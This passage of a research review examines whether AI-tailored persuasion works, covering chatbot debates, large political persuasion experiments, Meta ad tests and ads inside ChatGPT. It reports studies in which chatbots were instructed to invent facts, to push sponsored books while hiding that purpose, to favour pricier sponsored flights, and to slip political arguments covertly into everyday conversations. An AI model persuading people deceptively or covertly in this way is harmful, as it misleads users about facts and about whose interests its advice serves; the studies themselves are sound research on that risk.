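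People's ratings of the model's posts show no sign that tailoring helped. In the second experiment, its generic posts averaged 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its tailored posts 4.93. Posts tailored to the wrong person averaged 4.55. The first experiment showed the same pattern. Posts written by people showed no such drop when they reached the wrong reader, perhaps because people had made it less obvious whom they were writing for.

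The penalty was less consistent for donations. In the second experiment, the mismatched posts received 11.0% of the bonus, almost the same as the generic ones. Still, Caffier and colleagues advise charities to use a generic appeal if they aren't sure of their data. Data brokers often get even a person's gender wrong, so this advice would apply to many advertisers.

The six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so a charity whose post fits the reader may gain at another charity's expense without anyone giving more overall. That still benefits the advertiser, but it is not the same as persuading people to be more generous.

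### "When" or "if"?

After Hackenburg and Margetts published their study, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued in a letter that researchers should ask when AI improves tailored persuasion, not whether it does. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) describe two of the letter's objections. One is that GPT-4 had not tailored its messages enough. The other is that the experiment used "simple sociodemographics" instead of rich psychological traits, so a null result was to be expected.

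Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first point and deny having concluded that tailoring can't work. They had written in their original paper that better models or other methods might well succeed. But they call the second objection puzzling, because decades of research link party, race, age and gender to political opinions, and these are the data campaigns have. They add that they measured changes in attitudes in a large randomized experiment, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

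Teeny and Matz are right that we can learn little about tailoring to personality from a failure of tailoring to demographics. But if every null result can be blamed on the wrong kind of data, the claim that tailoring works becomes hard to test. In a fair test, one model would write generic messages, messages based on demographics and messages based on psychological traits, and some people would see messages meant for others. None of the experiments described here does all of this while measuring real changes in opinion.

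Earlier evidence also suggests that a lack of richer data may not be the problem. Tappin and colleagues needed only a single characteristic, such as party, to get their advantage. GPT-4 also had people's party, but gained nothing from it. The main difference is that Tappin and colleagues had tested which ads worked on which people, while GPT-4 had no such results to draw on. A language model with access to them might do much better than one with a longer description of the reader.

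In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) have since proposed sorting studies by the kind of personal data, the complexity of the tailoring and how the message reaches people. According to a Kellogg Insight article about their work, a common theme of the research is that individualized messages beat generic ones. That fits the Rome ads and the second donation experiment, but not the sneaker ads, the first donation experiment or either of the large political studies with GPT-4. In the same article, Teeny says more cautiously that AI is for now more useful for targeting people with ads than for personalizing messages.

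Newer models may change this, but a better model also writes better generic messages. In a second study, Meguellati and colleagues used GPT-5 and two other models from 2025 to write phone ads with no information about the reader, and added AI-generated pictures. Of 800 people who saw an AI ad next to a human one, 59% preferred the AI ad. In their earlier test with GPT-3.5, tailored AI ads and tailored human ads were about equally popular. The two studies differ in too many ways to measure progress, but the later one shows that a current model can do well against human advertisers without any information about the reader.

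## Experiments with chatbots that know the person

In a conversation, a language model can use personal data in every reply and change course when the person objects. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested how much such data helps in short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They recruited 900 people in the US and paired each with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

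Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and took about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far the ratings moved towards the opponent's side.

### What the 81% contains

In the best-known result, GPT-4 with personal data about the participant had 81% higher odds than a human opponent without it of bringing the participant closer to its side. That comparison combines two changes, replacing the human with GPT-4 and giving the opponent personal data. The table separates the two changes.

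| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data, against a human without | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without data, against a human without | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| A human with data, against a human without | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without | +49% | −3% to +128% |

The 81% combines the 22% increase from using GPT-4 with the 49% increase from giving it personal data (1.22 × 1.49 ≈ 1.81). Only the 49% measures the effect of tailoring, and it is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The original article reported P = 0.04 and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) attributes the lower P value to a calculation error and withdraws the conclusion. It advises caution about crediting the advantage to personalization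 alone, since GPT-4 may simply be persuasive in general.

Salvi and colleagues also express the 81% as a win rate. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. The same conversion gives about 60% for GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without it, with a range of 49% to 69%.

The 64.4% win rate is not the share of people who changed their minds. With every other kind of opponent, participants tended to end up agreeing more with the side they had been told to argue. Defending a position for ten minutes may have strengthened their belief in it, and part of GPT-4's advantage could be that it prevented this.

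The corrected article still states that GPT-4 used personal data more effectively than humans did. A rough calculation from the published ranges gives P ≈ 0.05 for that difference, so the evidence is borderline. The humans also had to read their opponent's profile while being timed, and a professional campaigner might have used it more effectively than a paid survey participant.

If the data did help, it is not obvious how. GPT-4's texts with and without personal data were very similar in style, for example in how analytical or emotional they were. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data affected which issues GPT-4 raised. With about 150 debates for each kind of opponent, though, they could reliably detect only a large effect.

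### A gain of 0.43 points

Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and seven turns. The researchers gave the models personal data in three ways:

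- They added the participant's initial attitude score to the model's instructions, along with the reasons the participant had written down for it.
- They trained models to imitate successful conversations, and included the participants' attitudes, reasons and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They used all this information in a "reward model", a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction.

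Personal data added an average of 0.43 percentage points across all methods and experiments, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64. Chatbots without the data moved people by 8.5 points, so the data made them about 5% more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment with single messages could easily have missed an effect this small, because its margin of error was about five times as large.

The results of the debate and conversation studies are compatible. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to about 5% higher odds, the measure Salvi and colleagues used. That is within their range of −3% to +128%, though close to the bottom.

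The supplement breaks the average down into eleven estimates, from −0.20 to 0.94 points. The two highest, 0.89 and 0.94, came from open-source models that used the reward model, which had learned from more than 56,000 conversations what kinds of replies changed people's minds. Without the reward model or any other persuasion training, the same open-source models gained only 0.25 points from personal data. This is consistent with the experiments by Tappin and colleagues, which suggested that a persuader benefits more from test results than from a longer description of the person.

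But the pattern reversed in the third experiment, which used more advanced commercial models. Personal data added 0.77 points without the reward model and 0.35 points with it. The margins of error on all these estimates are too wide to show which way of using personal data works best, but the results make it unlikely that any of the three methods adds several points.

### Other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

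The same experiments also varied the model, its training and its instructions, so they show how the effect of personal data compares with the effects of other things a campaign could change.

| Change | Added effect, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the chatbot personal data | 0.43 | 5% |
| Adding a reward model to a commercial model | 0.63 | 6% |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 | 15% |
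| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 27% |
| Adding a reward model to an open-source model | 2.32 | 32% |
| Replacing a 200-word message with a conversation (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 41% |
| Replacing a 200-word message with a conversation (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 52% |

The relative gains are measured from different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable. The paper's figures for GPT-4o are also slightly inconsistent, since 2.94 points is 48% of the 6.1 points reported for the written message. Either way, a conversation added around seven times as much as personal data did.

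Training can make small models much more persuasive. The reward model increased the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two open-source models in the second experiment, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 51%. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August one, although the two were thought to be the same size. A campaign that switched to the newer version would therefore have gained about eight times as much as one that collected data on every voter.

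Two of the strategies in the models' instructions depend on understanding the listener. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing involves asking about people's experiences and listening without judging. Compared with telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, moral reframing was 0.8 points less persuasive and deep canvassing was 1.5 points less. Skilled humans may do both better than these models did, but the most successful instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which requires no insight into the listener.

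This success came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% with other instructions to 62% with the fact-based one. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

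The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by choosing the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot in the experiments. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot.

### What a chatbot learns without a profile

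The 0.43 points measure only the gain from having personal data *before* the conversation. A chatbot can also adapt to what the person says during it. If a voter's first message about the tram is "It'll cost a fortune", a chatbot without a profile can catch up with one that already knew about this worry.

Much of the data that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbot in their experiments was the participant's attitude and the reasons for it. People tend to mention these when they argue about politics, so a chatbot without the data was especially likely to learn them from the conversation, and could do so quickly. The comparison may therefore show only the benefit of knowing them from the start.

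The gain from conversation, about three points, includes the effect of this kind of adaptation, but also the effects of other differences between a conversation and a 200-word message. A nine-minute conversation gives the model time to present more arguments, and people may pay more attention when they have to reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* can't separate these effects. In the smaller experiments of *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, conversation brought no clear gain over a generic message.

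Researchers could isolate the effect of adaptation by showing some people a series of replies that the chatbot wrote for somebody else. These people would read as many words and claims as in a real conversation, but the replies wouldn't address their objections. This would be the conversational version of a mismatched message and would have the same weakness, because the irrelevant replies might annoy people. A better control might be a long message with the same number of arguments.

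A chatbot that remembers someone for months might also learn things that neither a questionnaire nor a nine-minute conversation reveals, such as which kinds of argument the person has accepted before. The participants in these studies had not talked to the chatbot before, so the results provide little evidence about an assistant that people use every day.

### A presidential election in Poland

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues removed personalization from some conversations about the 2025 Polish presidential election. Their 2,118 participants talked to a chatbot that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Other conversations used the standard chatbot, one that avoided facts and evidence, or one that the researchers call "non-specific".

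After talking to the standard chatbot, participants were 9.5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Trzaskowski if it had argued for him than if it had argued for Nawrocki. Without personalization, this gap was an estimated 1.8 points smaller, but the 95% range runs from 8.3 points smaller to 4.7 points larger. The gap in support for Nawrocki was 6.3 points with the standard chatbot and an estimated 0.4 points larger without personalization, with a similarly wide range. Personalization also made no significant difference to answers about a possible second round.

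These results are compatible with no benefit from personal data or with a benefit of several points. The experiment was far too small to detect a gain as small as the 0.43 points Hackenburg and colleagues found.

Personalization did seem to matter for turnout in one group. The standard pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the pro-Nawrocki one. Removing personalization lowered this effect by a significant 5.2 points (P = 0.016), which eliminated it.

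That result should be treated with caution because the effect also disappeared with the non-specific chatbot and nearly disappeared with the one that avoided facts. The researchers compared all three modified chatbots with the same standard one. If the standard chatbot's conversations with Trzaskowski supporters went unusually well by chance, every modification would appear to weaken the effect. Among Nawrocki supporters, the standard pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no significant effect on turnout, so there was no clear effect for removing personalization to weaken.

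Using facts made a clearer difference. Participants placed themselves on a 100-point scale between the two candidates, and the standard chatbots moved them about 5 points towards the candidate the chatbot supported. Chatbots that avoided facts moved them 1.9 points when arguing for Trzaskowski and 0.4 points when arguing for Nawrocki. In a similar experiment before the 2025 Canadian election, avoiding facts roughly halved the effect.

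### Champion debaters against AI

If personal data adds so little, chatbots must get most of their persuasive power from something else. To look for its source, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people compete with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In four experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with either a model or a human, without being told which.

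The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the political issues, had three weeks' notice and eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group that had a non-political chat. The AI models moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, with a 95% range from 3.1 to 6.1. The models' lead was 8.2 points over ordinary survey participants and 5.9 points over professional fundraisers.

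The researchers then invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, and 43 came. They could practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant, and remained 4.1 points below the AI's.

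The AI lost its lead when it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When its replies were limited to about 55 words and delayed by about 92 seconds, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to 1.6.

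The restricted AI could still respond to what people wrote, and its conversations had as many turns as before, so a better understanding of each person can't explain much of the AI's lead over the debaters. The biggest change was in the amount of information, which fell from about 37 factual claims per conversation to about 12. Across all the types of human and AI persuader in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

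That correlation alone would not prove that the claims persuaded people, since persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. The restriction is stronger evidence because the researchers imposed it at random, but it changed length and speed together and may also have left the AI less room to address people's concerns. With the restricted AI, people's ratings of how understood they felt were 6.8 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned were each almost 12 points lower.

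The AI's lead was also similar for different kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant lead in 45 of 49 subgroups. Only two of 14 characteristics, the person's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue, significantly affected its size, and neither is a demographic or personality trait.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers who had worked with the charity's canvassing firm raised it by 7 pence. As before, the AI had instructions to use information, here concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

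### Many arguments instead of the right one

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might persuade people. Each claim may add a little, a long list of claims may make a case look strong, or more claims may raise the chance that one appeals to the listener. If the third reason is right, a chatbot can make up for not knowing someone by saying more. For example, a tram campaigner with one sentence has to guess whether a voter cares about step-free boarding, traffic or the cost, while a chatbot with 300 words can cover all three and see which one the voter responds to.

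Personal data would then be most useful where space is short, as in an ad or a text message. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, and the estimated benefit of personal data was much larger than in the longer conversations of *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. This hints that length matters, but the debate estimate was very uncertain, and GPT-4's 200-word messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment gained nothing from demographic data. To test the idea directly, researchers would have to vary both reply length and personal data in the same experiment.

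The persuasive effect of a conversation can also fade substantially over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their first three debating experiments again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. If the benefit of personal data fades at the same rate as the AI's overall effect, a gain of 0.43 points would shrink to about 0.06 points by then.

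### Do false claims and manipulative tactics persuade better?

The falling accuracy of the most persuasive chatbots suggests a form of manipulation, since misrepresenting facts impairs people's ability to decide. But the false claims may not be what makes them persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama 3.1 405B to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the normal fact-based instruction, but it was no more persuasive (its effect was 0.7 points smaller, which was not a significant difference).

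The increase in false claims was small, so this is a weak test of deliberate lying, but the result fits the rest of the data. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made a chatbot more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference on policy topics, which suggests the same about emotional tactics such as guilt and fear. In both studies, the more manipulative instructions changed what the chatbot said more than they changed its effect on people.

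That is only partly reassuring, because people don't seem to notice when a chatbot misleads them. In the debating experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants who heard more false claims felt they had learned just as much as those who heard more true ones. False claims would help a dishonest campaign even if they were only as persuasive as true ones, because it could use them where the truth doesn't support its case.

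A fast stream of claims may be a problem even when the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may have given people less chance to question what they read. If so, the AI's advantage would come partly from overwhelming people's judgment, which is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion. But they point out that opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over the following months as the human persuaders did.

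None of these experiments tests whether personal data makes manipulation more effective. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* varied both personal data and false claims, but its published comparisons do not show whether a false claim works better when it is tailored to the listener. A direct test would give both honest and manipulative chatbots either a person's real profile or no profile. Researchers could then see whether the profile adds more than half a point when, for example, a manipulative chatbot knows what an anxious voter fears.

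Such a test would also have to deal with consent. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them. People who know this may be more guarded than someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for advice without knowing that a campaign is using it.

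## Tailored ads on live advertising platforms

Participants in the chatbot experiments had agreed to spend several minutes reading what the AI wrote. An ad on Facebook or Instagram has to get the attention of people who came for something else, and the platform's software selects which of them see it. El Fraihi and colleagues tested AI-written ads under these conditions and found that tailoring had a clearer effect on who saw an ad than on how people responded to it.

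### Three ways to tailor a hiking ad

The live tests used 13 ad texts, all for one Guardian article about walking the GR20, a mountain trail in Corsica. One text was generic. The other 12 covered four audiences (women, men, people aged 18 to 24, and people aged 55 or over) and three kinds of tailoring:

- *Tailored language* changes the tone or addresses the audience directly. The version for older adults begins "Fellow adventurers (55+)".
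- *Added themes* bring in ideas that the article doesn't contain but the audience is supposed to like. The version for women presents the trail as a story of empowerment.
- *Selective emphasis* picks out parts of the article that should suit the audience. The version for young adults is about a writer who recovered from burnout on the walk.

GPT-4o scored all the candidate ads, mainly for persuasiveness, and the researchers used the highest-scoring ad of each kind after checking it by hand. Some of the chosen ads hardly differ from each other. For example, the selective-emphasis ads for men and for women both open with an invitation to escape the mental grind and take on the physical challenge of the GR20.

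### Four live tests

El Fraihi and colleagues ran a separate test in the UK for each audience. They spent €20 a day for three days on each ad text, and the same on a version with only a picture. Each version reached between 482 and 816 people. The table shows how many of them liked, shared, saved or commented on the ad.

| Audience | Picture only | Generic text | Tailored language | Added themes | Selective emphasis |
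|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

No kind of tailoring raised engagement significantly overall. The researchers' statistical model compares each text with the picture alone. A comparison with the generic text is more useful, and the published figures allow a rough one. Across all four audiences, about 22% of people engaged with the tailored ads and about 21% with the generic one, a gap that could easily be due to chance (P ≈ 0.15). The picture alone also got about 21%. If adding text makes so little difference, there isn't much for tailoring to improve.

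The clearest effect was that tailored language significantly reduced engagement among older adults in the statistical model (P ≈ 0.005). In the test on older adults, 14% engaged with the "55+" ad and 19% with the generic one, though the picture alone did no better than the "55+" ad. Older readers may dislike an ad that starts by mentioning their age. The ad may also have been weak, since GPT-4o had given it the lowest score of the 13.

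Tailored language did about six points better than the generic text among women and among young adults. Either gap would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested, but the table allows 12 such comparisons, and neither gap would remain significant after correcting for that many.

Tailored ads did better on Meta's own measures. Meta estimates a "win rate" for each version, which is how likely it is to get engagement at the lowest cost, and a tailored ad had the highest win rate in all four tests. For young adults, an engagement cost €0.10 with tailored language and €0.13 with the generic text. El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that the delivery system favours tailored ads even when people don't respond to them more. That may be right, but three of the five versions in each test were tailored, so if all five had been equally good, a tailored one would still have come first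 in all four tests about 13% of the time.

### What people said they liked

The researchers also showed the four texts for each audience to 200 people from that audience, 800 in total, and asked which they found most appealing. Among men and women, 42% chose the generic text, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Among young adults, 37% did. The generic text was also their favourite when asked which ad they would be most likely to engage with, but it had no advantage in the live tests.

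Older adults were the exception. Only 14.5% of them preferred the generic text, and 28.5% preferred the one with added themes. When asked what would appeal to other people like them, 37.5% picked the "55+" ad, which did poorly when older adults actually came across it. People seem to overestimate how much their peers like being addressed as a group. This is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments that measure the effect of tailoring by asking people how persuasive an ad seems.

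### Wording as a means of targeting

In a third experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues set no limits on gender or age and let Meta's system choose the viewers. They ran 30 identical copies of each ad for 12 hours. The table shows what percentage of the people reached belonged to the audience the text was written for.

| Text written for | Picture only | Tailored language | Added themes | Selective emphasis |
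|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Men | 62.7 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Aged 18–24 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Aged 55+ | 14.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |

Changing only the text shifted ad delivery by up to about eight points towards women or young adults. Ali and colleagues had already found that bodybuilding and cosmetics ads reach different people, but those products appeal to different people. Here the product, picture and link were the same, and the difference came from a single instruction to a language model.

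An advertiser can therefore target people through wording. If a platform or a law forbids selecting an audience by gender, an advertiser can still get part of the effect by writing for women. The targeting may even be accidental, as when someone asks a chatbot for a livelier text and gets one that Meta's system associates with men.

Wording is an imprecise way to select an audience, however. The ad that most changed the gender balance of its audience still went mostly to men, whereas an advertiser who is allowed to target women can select them directly. Wording therefore adds most where ordinary targeting is forbidden or where the platform treats the advertiser's chosen audience as only a suggestion.

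Tailoring can also backfire. Two of the three texts written for older adults cut that group's share of the audience from about one in seven to one in twelve. The number of older people reached also fell, from roughly 530 to 400, although the ads reached more people in total. A poor response from older adults can't fully explain this, because the text with added themes had the highest engagement rate in the live test for that group. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that the ad system had already predicted little interest in the article among older people, and that the new wording didn't change this prediction but made the ad seem less relevant to everyone else.

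They argue that the main risk of AI-written ads may be this influence over who sees what, more than any extra power to persuade individuals. Their delivery results support the point about exposure well, but the point about persuasion rests on a test that could have missed a modest benefit from tailoring. Its results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 16% over the generic text. As in other tests on Meta's platforms, the versions were delivered differently, so the people who saw each one may have differed. The tests also covered only one article, very broad groups and models from 2024, and they measured likes and comments rather than votes or purchases.

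### Ad text trained on past clicks

Meta has run a much larger trial. Its Text Generation tool suggests variations on an ad that an advertiser has written. The advertiser can use up to five versions, and the delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a new model, AdLlama, for this tool.

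The researchers started with old ads that had run with several texts but the same picture and audience settings. In each pair of texts, they marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They used these pairs to train a reward model for clicks, then trained AdLlama to write texts that score highly on that model.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the earlier model, a relative gain of 6.7%, with a 95% range from 0.7% to 13%. All the study's authors work or used to work for Meta, but the random assignment makes the result fairly credible.

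The trial compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much AI improves on human writers. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) compared human-written ad texts with those of a different model that also learned from clicks. The model's texts raised the click rate by 1.11% in relative terms. At a click rate of 3%, that is one extra click for every 3,000 views.

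Neither gain is evidence for tailoring to individuals. AdLlama's reward model scores the text without any information about the reader. Suppose the tram campaign has two texts. Text A gets clicks from 3% of pensioners and 1% of students, while text B gets clicks from 2.1% of both. If the audience is half pensioners and half students, A averages 2.0% and B averages 2.1%, so B will rank higher in the training data and the model will learn to write more like B. Tailoring would mean showing A to the pensioners and B to the students, for an average of 2.55%. Training on total clicks favors the best single message and can steer a model away from texts that work very well on one group.

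Some tailoring may still have contributed to the 6.7%. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations, which gave the delivery system more to choose from. If an advertiser uploads both tram texts, the system can learn to show A to pensioners even if the language model had no information about them. The trial can't show how much of the 6.7% came from better writing, a larger choice of texts, or a change in who saw the ads. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that clicks are only a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily.

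### Conversations as data for ads

Chatbots also give platforms a new source of data. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help decide which ads and posts they see. Roytburg (2025) reported the plan for Fortune when Meta announced it. The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* gives the example of someone who discusses hiking with the assistant and then sees more hiking ads and groups. Meta says it leaves out sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views.

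People can't opt out of Meta using their AI chats to target ads, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*. The privacy company Proton lists the EU, the UK and South Korea as exceptions. EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta's Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025) reports that 36 advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop the plan.

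Adding chatbot conversations to the data used for ads improves targeting, not tailoring. The improvement could be valuable. Advertisers already gain a good deal from data about what people do on other websites, and someone who asks a chatbot to compare hiking boots reveals more than someone who visits a shoe shop's website. But Meta already has a lot of data about its users, so conversations may add much less than they would be worth on their own.

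### Ads inside chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest plans. By 21 October 2026, the ad business had grown to more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which also reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Google had put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). When ChatGPT's ads launched, Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic was marketing its refusal to run ads and that Google was keeping ads out of its standalone assistant.

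OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads. Advertisers don't see the chats. The ads are labelled, appear below the answer and don't influence it. The company's rules for the test kept ads away from subjects such as health and politics, so the tram campaign could not have advertised next to a conversation about the local election.

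Much of ChatGPT's ad system resembles existing ad platforms. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes an auction that combines bids with relevance, and a setting that optimizes for purchases or sign-ups. Advertisers can add "context hints" about the conversations in which their product would be relevant. Unlike earlier systems, ChatGPT's uses a language model to interpret what the person wants over several turns of conversation, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. AI therefore does the targeting, even if a human wrote the whole ad.

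Since late October 2026, AI may also change an ad's wording. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can alter headlines, resize images, translate text and change which page an ad links to, to make the ad more relevant. It can do so in real time, based on the conversation, according to *ChatGPT Ads, l'AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (2026) in the Italian trade publication Engage. *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (Southern, 2026) explains that the setting is on by default, though advertisers can turn it off.

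OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. Someone who clicks on an ad can talk to a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. Researchers have studied conversational persuasion in experiments, and Sponsored Agents bring it into ordinary advertising, although the people who reach the chatbot have already shown interest in the product.

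### When the chatbot does the selling

An independent experiment suggests that it matters a great deal whether a chatbot merely displays an ad or argues for the product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

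| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, but the share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The warning and labels didn't reduce it significantly. When the chatbot tried to hide its purpose, only about 15% of people noticed any bias. That version is manipulative because it works by deceiving people about whose interests the advice serves.

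However, the jump from 22% to 61% overstates what AI adds to current advertising. The sponsored books were random, so the search page promoted books to people with no particular reason to want them, and people chose them barely more often than the 20% expected by chance. A real advertiser would have used targeting. The experiment also had no chatbot that gave everyone the same sales pitch, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from adapting to each reader's tastes. Finally, the choice cost people nothing, and most took a dollar instead of the book when offered one, whichever way they had chosen.

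OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's standard ads out of its answers, but models could promote sponsored products within them. *Just Ask for a Table* describes earlier tests of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the company running the chatbot mildly encouraged them to. It also reports that asking the chatbot for a comparison table is an easy defence.

### Where existing targeting ends and AI begins

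These tools make it hard to tell which part of an ad's effect comes from AI. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT how to prepare for a hike on the GR20. One model infers that the person will need boots, the auction picks a shop's ad, and another model changes the headline from "Boots for every season" to "Boots for rocky trails". If the person buys a pair, the choice of ad alone may have led to the sale. To measure the new headline's effect, OpenAI would have to show the same ad in the same conversations, but keep the original headline in a randomly chosen half of them.

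Even that test would compare two AI systems, because a language model would have chosen the ad in both cases. Meta also uses machine learning to choose who sees an ad, even when the advertiser turns off all the generative tools, so "existing ad targeting" already involves AI.

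## AI persuasion in ordinary use and in campaigns

A company that controls a chatbot could instruct the model to slip a political argument into everyday conversations. The model might already have a good deal of information about its users. Unlike a labeled ad, the persuasion would be hidden, so users would have little reason to be on their guard. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of persuasion on 3,160 American voters.

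### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, a voice mode and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters by email, mostly in California and Florida. People who already used another chatbot could bring a document in which it had summarised their preferences, and the new assistant then drew on that document. For four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by planning trips, checking political claims and doing similar tasks. The researchers then randomly split them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

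- For 1,422 people, the assistant covertly argued against their existing opinion on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Its instructions were to add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

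Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is easy to bring up when someone mentions jobs, taxes or money. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

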